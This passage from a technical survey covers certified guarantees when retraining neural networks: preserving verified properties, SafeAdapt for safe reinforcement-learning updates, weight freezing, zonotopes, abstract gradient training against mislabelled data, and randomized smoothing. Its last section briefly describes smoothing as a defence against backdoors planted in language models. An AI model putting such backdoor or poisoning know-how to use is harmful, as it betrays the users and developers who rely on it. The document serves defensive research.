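2. During training, a penalty discourages neurons from leaving their recorded ranges on these inputs.
3. The method checks each certificate and, if it no longer holds, tries to verify the property again.
4. If that fails, the method adjusts the biases to bring the neurons back into range. It drops any certificate that it cannot restore.

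The guarantee covers only the certificates that remain at the end so, unlike with a certified region, the developer does not know before the update which properties will still hold. The weights can move much further, though, because the method does not have to certify all the other networks that training might have produced.

Adjusting a bias shifts a neuron's whole range up or down, so it cannot make a new range fit inside a narrower recorded one. The method then looks for limits it can relax. One network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system was required not to select its first output, and no choice of biases restored the original limits. But the recorded limits kept the third output above the first, which was enough to satisfy the property. The method relaxed limits that did not affect this comparison and then found suitable biases. Accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 percent.

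This was the only one of 45 networks that needed the repair. Pham and Sun preserved all the properties they had verified: one for each of 42 ACAS Xu networks, robustness around 25 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and fairness for 10 people in census data. Robustness here means that small changes to every pixel don't change the label, so each proof covers a continuous set of images.

For the images, they also compared retraining once on five new classes with retraining four times on two new classes each time. The table gives the final accuracy on all ten classes and, in brackets, how many of the 25 robustness properties still held. "Extra samples" means using only the first part of the method. "Old data" means keeping 20 percent of the original training data.

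| Test | Ordinary retraining | Extra samples only | Old data only | Full method | Full method and old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retrained once | 46.9% (0) | 75.3% (25) | 93.0% (23) | 74.7% (25) | 93.2% (25) |
| MNIST, retrained four times | 19.5% (0) | 33.4% (25) | 90.1% (25) | 34.2% (25) | 89.5% (25) |
| CIFAR-10, retrained once | 37.0% (0) | 29.6% (25) | 46.8% (4) | 33.0% (25) | 39.8% (25) |
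| CIFAR-10, retrained four times | 17.4% (0) | 19.5% (25) | 45.8% (8) | 18.2% (25) | 33.8% (25) |

The extra samples alone preserved every property in these four tests. Training tricks that need little compute may therefore work as well as the full method for a developer who can verify the network again after each update.

Keeping the certificates did not stop the network from forgetting much of what it had learned. After four rounds of retraining on MNIST without old data, the network trained with the full method still had all 25 certificates, which covered images of zeros and ones. Its accuracy was 64.4 percent on zeros, 78.1 percent on ones, 0 percent on the digits from 2 to 7, and above 95 percent on the newest digits, 8 and 9.

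Preserving the properties also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. With old data available, the full method kept all 25 properties instead of 8 after four rounds, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

Pham and Sun also add neurons for the new classes, and the old certificates set no limits on these. If the old neurons stay in range, the correct old class still scores higher than the other old classes, but a new class could outscore them all. To rule this out, the verifier has to check the property again with the new outputs included.

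*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) also constrains neurons instead of weights, because interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. The method records a range containing most of the values each classifier layer received on earlier tasks, then penalizes changes to the layer's output for inputs in that range. A theorem bounds the change in each layer in terms of the remaining penalty, which the developer knows only after training. The theorem does not cover the large model that supplies the classifier's inputs. After the last task in one test, 96 to 97 percent of the individual values from earlier tasks were still in range. But if each example had 100 values that varied independently, each with a 97 percent chance of being in range, only about 5 percent of examples would have all 100 in range.

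### Do certified methods match uncertified ones?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that their method "matches or exceeds heuristic baselines for avoiding forgetting". A network can avoid forgetting by never changing, so this result is only interesting if the network also learns. In a separate class-incremental test with two digit-classification tasks, accuracy on the second task was only 20 percent when the weights were confined to an ordinary box. Choosing which weights could move raised it considerably, so the box's shape accounted for much of the low accuracy.

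Uncertified methods can also be much better at learning and remembering. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, LwF far outperformed InterContiNet and the other methods that restrict weights. LwF tries to preserve the network's outputs, so it can allow large weight changes that leave those outputs nearly the same. A box has to exclude such changes if moving only some of the weights would break the property.

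Uncertified constraints may also fail to prevent forgetting even when they are satisfied. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) examines several such methods in language models fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. One of them, GEM, adjusts each update so that it should not increase the loss on stored examples. All 192 stored constraints held within numerical tolerance, and the other methods' protections also passed their checks, but the models still forgot tasks. A certified region constrains accuracy directly, so this gap between satisfying the constraint and keeping accuracy cannot arise on the examples that the verifier checked. But the certified experiments with language models cover only a linear layer, while the uncertified methods update weights inside the model.

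## Can a reinforcement-learning policy be updated under such a proof?

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn a new task and stay provably safe on the old one if its weights stay inside a certified region, but researchers have shown this only in small grid worlds where a developer can list every dangerous situation. The network in these experiments is a policy, which at each step takes the current state, such as the agent's position, and gives a probability for each available action.

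### Why the old test states are not enough

Updating a policy changes the states it encounters, unlike updating an image classifier, which does not change the photographs people give it. Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a junction, so a test set gathered while it works contains only states from the left-hand corridor. If an update makes it turn right, a proof for all the old states does not cover any states in the new corridor. The statistical correction described earlier doesn't help either, because it needs examples from the distribution that the updated network will face, and each network in the region can produce a different distribution.

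Errors can also build up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can resist small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

One response is to limit how much the policy's behavior changes, so that it keeps visiting similar states. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) limit the average change in action probabilities at each update. Their theorem allows the expected safety cost to exceed its limit by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much future costs count. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000.

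Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, bound the probability of a violation instead. If the old policy breaks the safety rule in at most a share ε of episodes, and no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, the new policy breaks it in at most

ε · α^T

of episodes with T steps. With ε = 0.001 and α = 1.05, the bound is 13 percent for 100 steps and exceeds 100 percent from 142 steps on. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it at a risk level the user chooses. This guarantee is also probabilistic.

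### Listing every dangerous state

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, avoids the problem with a list of states that does not depend on any policy. The developer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe in a state if it has any chance of leading directly to a hazard. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The method lists all such states, with the safe actions in each, and requires the policy's most probable action to be safe in every one.

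Frozen Lake, one of the two test environments, is a grid with holes in the ice. The agent can move left, right, up or down. If a cell has a hole to its right, moving right from it is unsafe, so the cell goes on the list. Cells with no unsafe move can be left out.

The list makes one-step checks sufficient for a whole run. If an agent starts in a safe state and always takes a safe action, every action leads to another safe state. This is true for any safe starting state and any route, so it still holds when an update changes the route.

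The argument works only if every listed state has at least one safe action. This is easy to arrange on a grid where the agent can stop or turn back, but a car heading for a wall at high speed may be safe now and unable to avoid a crash two steps later. The developer would have to label such states as hazards themselves, which requires knowing how the car moves. To cover dangers more than one step ahead, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a program that overrides unsafe actions.

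The drawback is that the region must also be safe in critical states that no sensible policy would visit. Each extra state either shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged.

### When is the most probable action safe?

SafeAdapt searches for a box in which the total probability S of a state's M safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M). The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(1 + M), while the unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action is safe.

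No lower threshold would work for every policy. If three safe actions and one unsafe action each have probability 1/4, the total probability of the safe actions, S, is exactly 3/4 and all four actions tie. Moving a tiny amount of probability from a safe action to the unsafe one lowers S to just below 3/4 and makes the unsafe action the most probable.

SafeAdapt sets one threshold for the whole list by using the largest M of any listed state. This is sound because the threshold, M/(1 + M), rises with M. In a grid with four moves, a listed state has at most three safe moves, so the threshold is at most 3/4.

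A safe policy can still fail this test. In the paper's example, a state has one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions with probability 0.1875 each. The safe action is the most probable, but S is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5. This example contradicts the paper's Proposition 1(4) as printed, under which a policy is unsafe in any state where S does not exceed the threshold. The surrounding text correctly treats low values as inconclusive, and the safety theorem does not use that part of the proposition, so the error does not affect the guarantee.

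With K actions in total, an S below 1/(1 + K − M) proves that the policy is unsafe. This bound is 0.2 in the example. Between 0.2 and 0.5, S alone doesn't determine whether the policy is safe, and raising S can make a safe policy unsafe. Suppose instead that there are three actions and the first two are safe. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, S is 0.60 and the policy chooses a safe action. Changing the probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises S to 0.61 but makes the policy choose the unsafe action. The search therefore has to enforce the threshold, not just increase S.

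Anisimov and colleagues reduce the loss by sharpening the probabilities. They multiply the network's scores by a factor between 10 and 1,000 before converting them into probabilities, choosing the smallest factor at which the original policy passes. This leaves the order of the actions unchanged. In the five-action example, a factor of 10 raises S from 0.25 to about 0.82, so the policy passes.

### Results on two small worlds

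In the second environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and must avoid poisoned ones. The old and new tasks differ in where the holes or apples are. Before computing a region, Anisimov and colleagues fine-tuned the original policy until it was safe in every listed state. They then trained it on the new task with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and clipped the weights to the box after each update.

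The box covers every layer of the policy network, which has two hidden layers. That is about 5,600 weights and biases for the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake and about 73,000 for Poisoned Apple. PPO also trains a second network to estimate future rewards, but its weights can change freely because it does not choose actions.

The table gives averages over 10 runs with different random seeds. EWC is elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method from the classifier experiments. Before the update, the reward on the old task was 1.00 in Frozen Lake and 1.96 in Poisoned Apple.

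| Environment | Method | Critical states handled safely | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
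| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Each run either passes or fails, so 10 percent means one run in ten. On Frozen Lake, the agent still acted safely in 88 percent of the critical states after ordinary fine-tuning, but a single bad choice on its route is enough to drop it into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, the bad choices were in states the agent did not reach from its usual start, so testing complete runs would have missed them. They could still matter if the agent started somewhere else.

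SafeAdapt guarantees that an updated policy stays safe, but not that it still performs the old task well. In Poisoned Apple, the policy's reward on the old task fell by more than half, exactly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee allows this because an agent that wanders forever without touching a poisoned apple satisfies it. On Frozen Lake, nine of the ten SafeAdapt policies still reached the old goal, though the certificate does not require this.

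Anisimov and colleagues also tested three sizes of Frozen Lake with a diagonal layout. SafeAdapt was safe on the old task in every run, while ordinary fine-tuning was never safe. Ordinary fine-tuning and EWC always solved the new task.

| Grid | Critical states, ordinary fine-tuning | Critical states, EWC | Safe runs, EWC | Old goal reached, SafeAdapt | New goal reached, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
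| 4 × 4 | 53% | 67% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 52% | 74% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 49% | 79% | 12% | 88% | 88% |

The table captions give 10 runs for every size, but the figures of 88 and 12 percent match seven and one out of eight runs. If there were eight runs on the largest grid, SafeAdapt failed to learn the new task in one of them. The region may have excluded every good policy in that run, or training may have stopped too early. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network and training settings for all three sizes, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

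### How much the experiments prove

The comparison with EWC favors SafeAdapt in one respect, because SafeAdapt uses the list of safe actions during the update, while EWC only penalizes changes to weights that mattered on the old training states. A fairer baseline would add the list to the training data and penalize unsafe choices directly. It would offer no guarantee in advance, but a developer could check exactly whether the finished policy was safe by running it on every listed state, which on an 8 × 8 grid means at most 64 inputs. The certified region is more useful when nobody can run this check after each update, such as when the agent keeps learning after deployment.

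A developer with the same list could also block the unsafe actions while the agent runs and leave the weights unrestricted. Anisimov and colleagues object that such a shield adds a component that must keep working, and can hide that the policy itself is no longer safe.

Frozen Lake is also easier than it looks because the input includes a task label. If the label is 0 in the old task and 1 in the new one, the first-layer weights attached to it multiply zero in every old state. They can change by any amount without affecting the old behavior, and in the new task they act as an extra adjustable bias for each hidden neuron. The policy can then choose different moves in the same cell depending on the task. Poisoned Apple has no task label, although its input shows where the apples are, which often identifies the task.

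The theorem itself has narrower limits than the phrase "provably safe" might suggest:

- The states and actions must be finite and few enough to list. Dividing each of four continuous variables into 100 steps already gives 100 million states, and the policy must then treat all points within a cell alike.
- The labels must be right and stay right. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, warns that fixed safety rules can become obsolete when the environment changes. A new hole in the old lake would make the list incomplete.
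- The agent must always take its most probable action. PPO instead samples actions at random during training, so the proof does not cover exploration in the old environment. In the five-action example, sampling would pick an unsafe action three times out of four.
- The guarantee covers only the old task. The agent can fall into the new task's holes while it learns, and no theorem ensures that the region contains a policy that solves the new task.

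For the last of these reasons, a developer would still need to test the updated policy in its new conditions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends testing robots under both previous and current conditions after an update. SafeAdapt could replace only the safety part of the test under previous conditions.

### Continuous states

Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states and longer sequences of tasks to future work. Papers published later in 2026 handle continuous states, but they don't fix a safe region of weights in advance.

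*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. From each safe state, the next value of B may be at most λ times the current one, with λ between 0 and 1. B therefore never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. When a new obstacle appears, the method repairs the certificate in a box around the obstacle and changes the policy there only if necessary. It then checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the system crosses between them.

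The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles in four test systems, usually within tens of seconds, and reduced the reward by an average of 16.2 percent. The guarantee after repair covers both old and new hazards, unlike SafeAdapt's, but the developer must recompute it for each new obstacle.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, which is easier to verify. The verifier follows all possible states step by step and finds regions that lead to a failure. Training then starts half its episodes in those regions, and the verifier checks the new tree. On a task where a car must swing out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car gets out within 200 steps from every starting position. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half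 the required 200. One tree with a nearly perfect average reward was provably safe for only 27 steps.

Both methods need a model of how the system moves, whereas SafeAdapt needs only the labels for unsafe actions. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) also relies on a model, but uses it before learning begins. The drone's policy can choose only among controllers already certified as safe to use in any order. Every setting of the policy's weights is then safe under the model's assumptions, so retraining needs no box or projection. However, the drone can never learn to do anything outside those controllers.

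## What makes a certified region larger or better placed?

A developer can make a certified region more useful by freezing weights that the next task does not need, training the network to tolerate weight changes, or replacing the single box with a better shape. Two other methods change the guarantee instead, with one covering only limited changes to the training data and the other covering a network with random noise added to its weights. The evidence is clearest for freezing, which raised accuracy on a new task from 20 to 73 percent in a test on handwritten digits, but only by using data from that task.

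### Freezing some of the weights

Freezing some weights lets the others vary more within the same margin. If a neuron has 1,000 equal inputs and only 175 of its weights can vary, each of those 175 can move 5.7 times as far for the same worst-case shift as when all 1,000 vary.

Whether freezing the other 825 weights helps depends on the new task. If the new task's inputs are also all equal, freezing doesn't help, because the 175 free weights can change the neuron's output only as much as all 1,000 could before. If the new task has nonzero inputs only at those 175 weights, the output can change 5.7 times as much as before. The developer should therefore free the weights that matter more to the new task than to the old one.

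Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose which weights to freeze using two standard scores. A weight has high Fisher information if small changes to it strongly affect the predicted probabilities. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much each weight's movement reduced the loss during training. Without data from the next task, the developer computes a score on the old task and freezes the highest-scoring weights. With a sample from the next task, which they call a lookahead buffer, the developer computes the score on that sample and freezes the lowest-scoring weights.

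They tested both versions on their small convolutional digit network, with two tasks in the class-incremental setting. The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy on the second task over 15 runs with a lookahead buffer.

| Weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 37 ± 22% | 35 ± 18% |
| 70% | 53 ± 29% | 45 ± 31% |
| 80% | 67 ± 19% | 64 ± 26% |
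| 82.5% | 73 ± 18% | 73 ± 15% |
| 85% | 65 ± 19% | 67 ± 12% |
| 90% | 39 ± 22% | 38 ± 25% |
| 95% | 7 ± 14% | 5 ± 12% |

The gain is far larger than chance could explain, since the averages of 73 percent are uncertain by only about 4 or 5 points. But individual runs vary widely, and if they follow a normal distribution, about one in six falls below 55 to 58 percent. The result also depends heavily on the share of frozen weights, and 82.5 percent is the best of seven values on the same test. A developer would have to choose the share before seeing the result.

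Without future data, freezing 5 percent of the weights gave the best average, 39 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 or 25 points. Freezing 10 or 15 percent worked about as well, and the test is too noisy to distinguish between these values. Freezing half the weights lowered the average to 14 percent, which is worse than freezing none. One likely reason is that the two tasks rely on some of the same weights. A filter that detects strokes in one pair of digits is useful for the next pair too, and this version freezes it.

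The lookahead version assumes that the developer knows roughly what the model will need to learn later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give two examples: a medical system that will later cover more diseases and a language model that will later support more languages. A wrong guess makes the region less useful but not unsafe, because the verifier still certifies it on the old task. The digit test shows the favorable case, where the developer has anticipated the right task.

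The results were similar for linear classifiers on language-model embeddings. In every setting, classifiers with a lookahead buffer and 85 percent of their weights frozen did at least as well as those with an ordinary box. Without the buffer, freezing made little difference.

### Training the network to tolerate weight changes

A developer can also prepare the network before computing a region. In the single-layer formula of Tsai and colleagues, larger margins and smaller weights in the later layers both raise the certified half-width. Their training loss encourages both and has three terms:

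standard loss + λ · (worst-case change in the margin) + μ · (norm penalty),

where λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms. The norm penalty adds up the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights in each layer. It comes from their generalization bound, which is lower for networks with small weights.

The second term uses the theorem for several varying layers, which contains the error described earlier. The error does no harm during training, because a penalty can be useful without being a valid upper bound. But the developer still needs a sound verifier to certify the finished network.

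Tsai and colleagues trained their four-layer digit classifier with a half-width of 0.01 in the penalty, then attacked its weights with 200 gradient steps at several half-widths. The area under the curve of accuracy against half-width was about twice that of an ordinary network. Each penalty helped alone, but using both worked better. When they rounded the weights to 2 bits, the network lost a third as much accuracy as an ordinary one, and training took about as long. Simply training on attacked weights was not effective. These figures measure resistance to attacks or rounding, so they don't show how much the certified region grew.

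Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, train networks using a sound bound on how far the outputs can change when inputs, weights and neuron values are rounded by up to a set amount. Their slower method computes the bound by posing an optimization problem with products of unknowns, and their faster one uses interval bound propagation during training. They report nontrivial guaranteed accuracy for several networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and significantly better robustness after training. The same calculation covers retraining that stays within these rounding limits.

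A larger half-width does not always leave more room to learn. Suppose a developer doubles all the weights entering a hidden ReLU neuron and halves all the weights leaving it, so that the network still computes the same function. If only the incoming weights vary, they can now move twice as far, but each change has half the effect on the output, so the larger region contains the same functions as the smaller one. Testing whether tolerance training leaves more room to learn would require computing regions for both kinds of network and training each on a second task.

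### Slanted regions

A box cannot represent weight changes that are safe only in combination. Suppose a neuron's two inputs are both 1 in the old task, and its output of 1 must not become negative. If its weights change by a₁ and a₂, the output becomes 1 + a₁ + a₂. The box with the largest volume lets each weight fall by 1/2, and we can let each rise by 1/2 as well.

Suppose the new task has the inputs 1 and −1, so learning it requires a large difference a₁ − a₂. Inside the box, this difference is at most 1. But raising the first weight by 10 and lowering the second by 10 leaves the old output at 1 and makes the difference 20.

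A zonotope can include such changes. It consists of a center plus a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient with its own limits. It is a star set without any constraints that link the coefficients. In the example, a suitable zonotope is

(a₁, a₂) = α₁ · (1, −1) + α₂ · (1, 1),

with α₁ between −10 and 10 and α₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. The old output is 1 + 2α₂, which is never negative.

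Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention zonotopes as a possible shape, but their experiments use boxes. Zonotopes have several costs:

- Each direction needs a number for every weight. For a million weights, 1,000 directions take a billion numbers.
- Plain interval propagation would replace the zonotope with the smallest box around it. In the example, that box lets both weights fall by 10.5, so the verifier could not certify it. The verifier has to track the directions through the network, as ModelStar does.
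- Clipping each weight separately can leave the result outside the zonotope. The developer could instead train the coefficients and clip those.
- The changes have to cancel on all the old inputs. On an old input of (1, 0.9), each unit of α₁ changes the output by 0.1, so α₁ can no longer vary as freely.

If more than one layer varies, products of unknown weights also return and loosen the bounds.

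### Several boxes

A set of boxes can fit an irregular safe region better than one box. Suppose two weights can only increase, and the network is safe exactly when their increases total at most 1. The safe region is then a triangle of area 1/2. The largest box inside it lets each weight rise by 1/2 and has area 1/4. Adding a square of side 1/4 along each of the box's two outer edges raises the total to 3/8, or three quarters of the triangle. But with a million weights, there are far too many leftover corners to fill this way.

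A more practical use for several boxes is to prepare for different tasks. The boxes that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save during a search all come from one objective. They suggest computing boxes that favor different weights, so that a developer could have one box suited to new languages and another to new topics, then pick one when the task arrives. They leave testing this to future work. Each box would need its own search and certificate, but the developer could complete both before the new data exists.

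### Certifying again around the updated weights

A developer who has kept old data can instead recompute the box after each stage of training. In the neuron example, the first box lets each weight move by 1/2 in either direction. Training on the new task raises the first weight by 1/2 and lowers the second by 1/2. The old output is still 1, so a box of the same size fits around the updated weights. After ten rounds, the weights have moved by 5 and −5. The boxes have moved in the zonotope's slanted direction without the verifier having to represent it.

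Re-centering the box gives the weights room to move again only if the update leaves some margin. If training had lowered both weights by 1/2, the old output would be 0, and any box that let either weight fall further would be unsafe.

Each round needs a new proof on the old inputs, because the previous proof covers only its own box. This takes modest computing time for small networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured 12.9 seconds for one search on digits, so the maximum of seven recomputations per task would take about a minute and a half.

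The statistical drawback can be larger, because each round's certificate requires stored examples that played no part in earlier choices. With 15,000 stored examples and a single round, the Hoeffding correction is about 1.2 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. Splitting the examples into five groups of 3,000, one per round, raises the correction to about 3.2 points. The searches require additional examples.

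Another drawback of re-centering is that the developer does not know in advance whether the next box will be large enough to finish learning the task. Before each round, the developer knows only that training inside the current box is safe.

### Bounding where training can go

The methods so far choose a region and keep training inside it. *Abstract Gradient Training* reverses the order by computing a box that contains every possible result of training, and then checking the property over that box. The developer must know the starting weights and the training data, except for limited changes such as a few wrong labels. Each training step has four parts:

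1. Propagate each example through the network with interval weights to bound the outputs.
2. Work backward through the network to bound each example's gradient.
3. Find the lowest and highest average gradient that the allowed data changes could cause.
4. Subtract the learning rate times these averages from the weights' limits, using the highest average for the lower limit and the lowest for the upper limit.

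For example, suppose a weight's gradients on the four data points in a batch are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If someone might remove any one point, the average gradient lies between 2 and 3. If someone might replace any one point with arbitrary data, the new gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the training algorithm must clip all gradients to bound the average. If it clips them to between -5 and 5, the average lies between 0.25 and 3.5.

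If the property holds over the final box, training needs no projection.

The weakness is that the intervals never get narrower, even when training would bring different runs closer together. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step moves w a tenth of the way toward 1, so two runs that start 0.01 apart are only about 0.00005 apart after 50 steps. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated, so an interval that starts 0.01 wide grows by a tenth at each step and is about 1.2 wide after 50 steps.

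*Abstract Gradient Training* measures this loss of precision on a classifier with ten weights and 128 training points, where an attacker could flip one label. Intervals gave ranges for the ten final weights with a combined width of 339.7, in 2.2 seconds. An exact calculation over the whole training run gave 15.3, about 22 times narrower, but took 54 minutes. Trying every possible flip confirmed that each exact limit was reachable. A linear approximation gave 207.7 in 157 seconds. *MIBP-Cert* also computes the set of weights that manipulated data can produce, using an optimization method that handles products of unknowns.

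Intervals can still give useful guarantees when only the last layer varies. In one experiment, a network that distinguished normal from abnormal retinal scans was fine-tuned on a disease missing from its original training. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. Fine-tuning was guaranteed to improve on the original network's accuracy as long as an attacker could mislabel fewer than 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those showing the new disease.

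The interval method usually adds less time than training takes. It works best with large batches and few passes over the data, and its bounds are looser for problems with many classes. The order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate must stay fixed. The method therefore suits a developer who knows the new dataset and suspects errors in it, but not a company that publishes a model and wants a guarantee for whatever data other people train it on.

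### Adding noise to the weights

Randomized smoothing replaces the bounds with sampling, so it can handle networks that are too deep for interval methods. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) used it to protect watermarks. The owner of a network trains it to give prearranged answers on a set of trigger images. If another network gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. A thief may try to remove the watermark by fine-tuning, so the owner wants a guarantee that it survives small weight changes.

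The guarantee applies to a smoothed accuracy, which the owner estimates as follows:

1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
2. Measure the noisy network's accuracy on the trigger images.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the median.

Suppose a thief moves the weights by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The new smoothed accuracy is then at least the percentile

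Φ(−ε/σ)

of the original noisy accuracies, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For ε = σ, this is about the 16th percentile. If 84 percent of the original's noisy copies classify at least half of the trigger images correctly, at least half of the copies still do so after any move of length σ. The reason is that the noisy copies of the old and new weights come from overlapping distributions, and the overlap limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. Sampling only estimates the percentile, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

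Bansal and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with σ = 1. In their best result at distance 1 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy on the trigger images was 100 percent up to a distance of 0.6, 51 percent at 1, and 5 percent at 1.2. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 moved the weights by 2.85 in the first pass over the data, so at that speed they would travel a distance of 1 in about a third of a pass. At a learning rate of 0.001, they moved by 19.93 in the first pass.

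The watermark lasted much longer than the guarantee. After 50 passes at either learning rate, the smoothed accuracy was still 100 percent. But without noise, the fine-tuned networks classified only 9 to 11 percent of the trigger images correctly, so a guarantee about the smoothed network may be almost useless for predicting how the ordinary one behaves. This is acceptable for an owner who checks a suspected copy once, but a company that wanted to give its users smoothed answers would have to run noisy copies of the network in everyday use.

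Training the network to withstand the noise lowered its ordinary test accuracy from 89.3 to 86.0 percent. Raising σ to 1.2 improved certified accuracy at distance 1 from 51 to 98 percent, but lowered test accuracy to 84.2 percent. With the same training settings, σ = 1.5 did not work.

Bansal and colleagues also searched for weight changes that damage ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 1.8, they reduced it to 8.4 percent, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning moved the weights 2.85 in one pass, so no sound method could certify that network's accuracy over a ball of that radius, and a certified region would need a different shape to reach that far.

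### Smoothing language models

Two papers from 2025 apply smoothing to language models. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* uses it to defend against backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a pretrained model. The method adds noise to the model's weights and input texts. If the attacker's change is below a certified size, then, with a stated confidence, the smoothed model gives the same prediction as a model trained on clean data.

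*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) smooths a model's weights with random noise to certify a minimum level of performance after any fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a certain distance of their original values. This minimum is high enough to be useful only if the model sits in a "basin", a region where random noise hardly affects its performance on tasks. Outside a basin, the noisy copies of the model would already perform badly.

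A large basin for random noise still gives a small certified distance, because the noise changes every weight while the certificate covers a total move of only a few σ. With n weights, the noise has a length of about σ√n, which is about 84,000σ for 7 billion weights. Even if 10,000 noisy copies are tested and all pass, the certified distance at 99 percent confidence is only about 3.3σ.

If such a model keeps its abilities under noise a tenth as long as its weight vector, the certified distance is about 0.000004 of the weight vector's length. The smallest preference-training updates that Shiromani measured had a relative norm of 0.0004, about 100 times as large. For the certified region to cover them, the model would have to withstand noise about ten times as long as its weight vector.

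Smoothing fewer weights reduces the √n factor. If a developer trains only 10 million LoRA entries and adds noise to those alone, √n falls from 84,000 to about 3,200. The certificate then covers only changes to the LoRA entries, with the rest of the model fixed.
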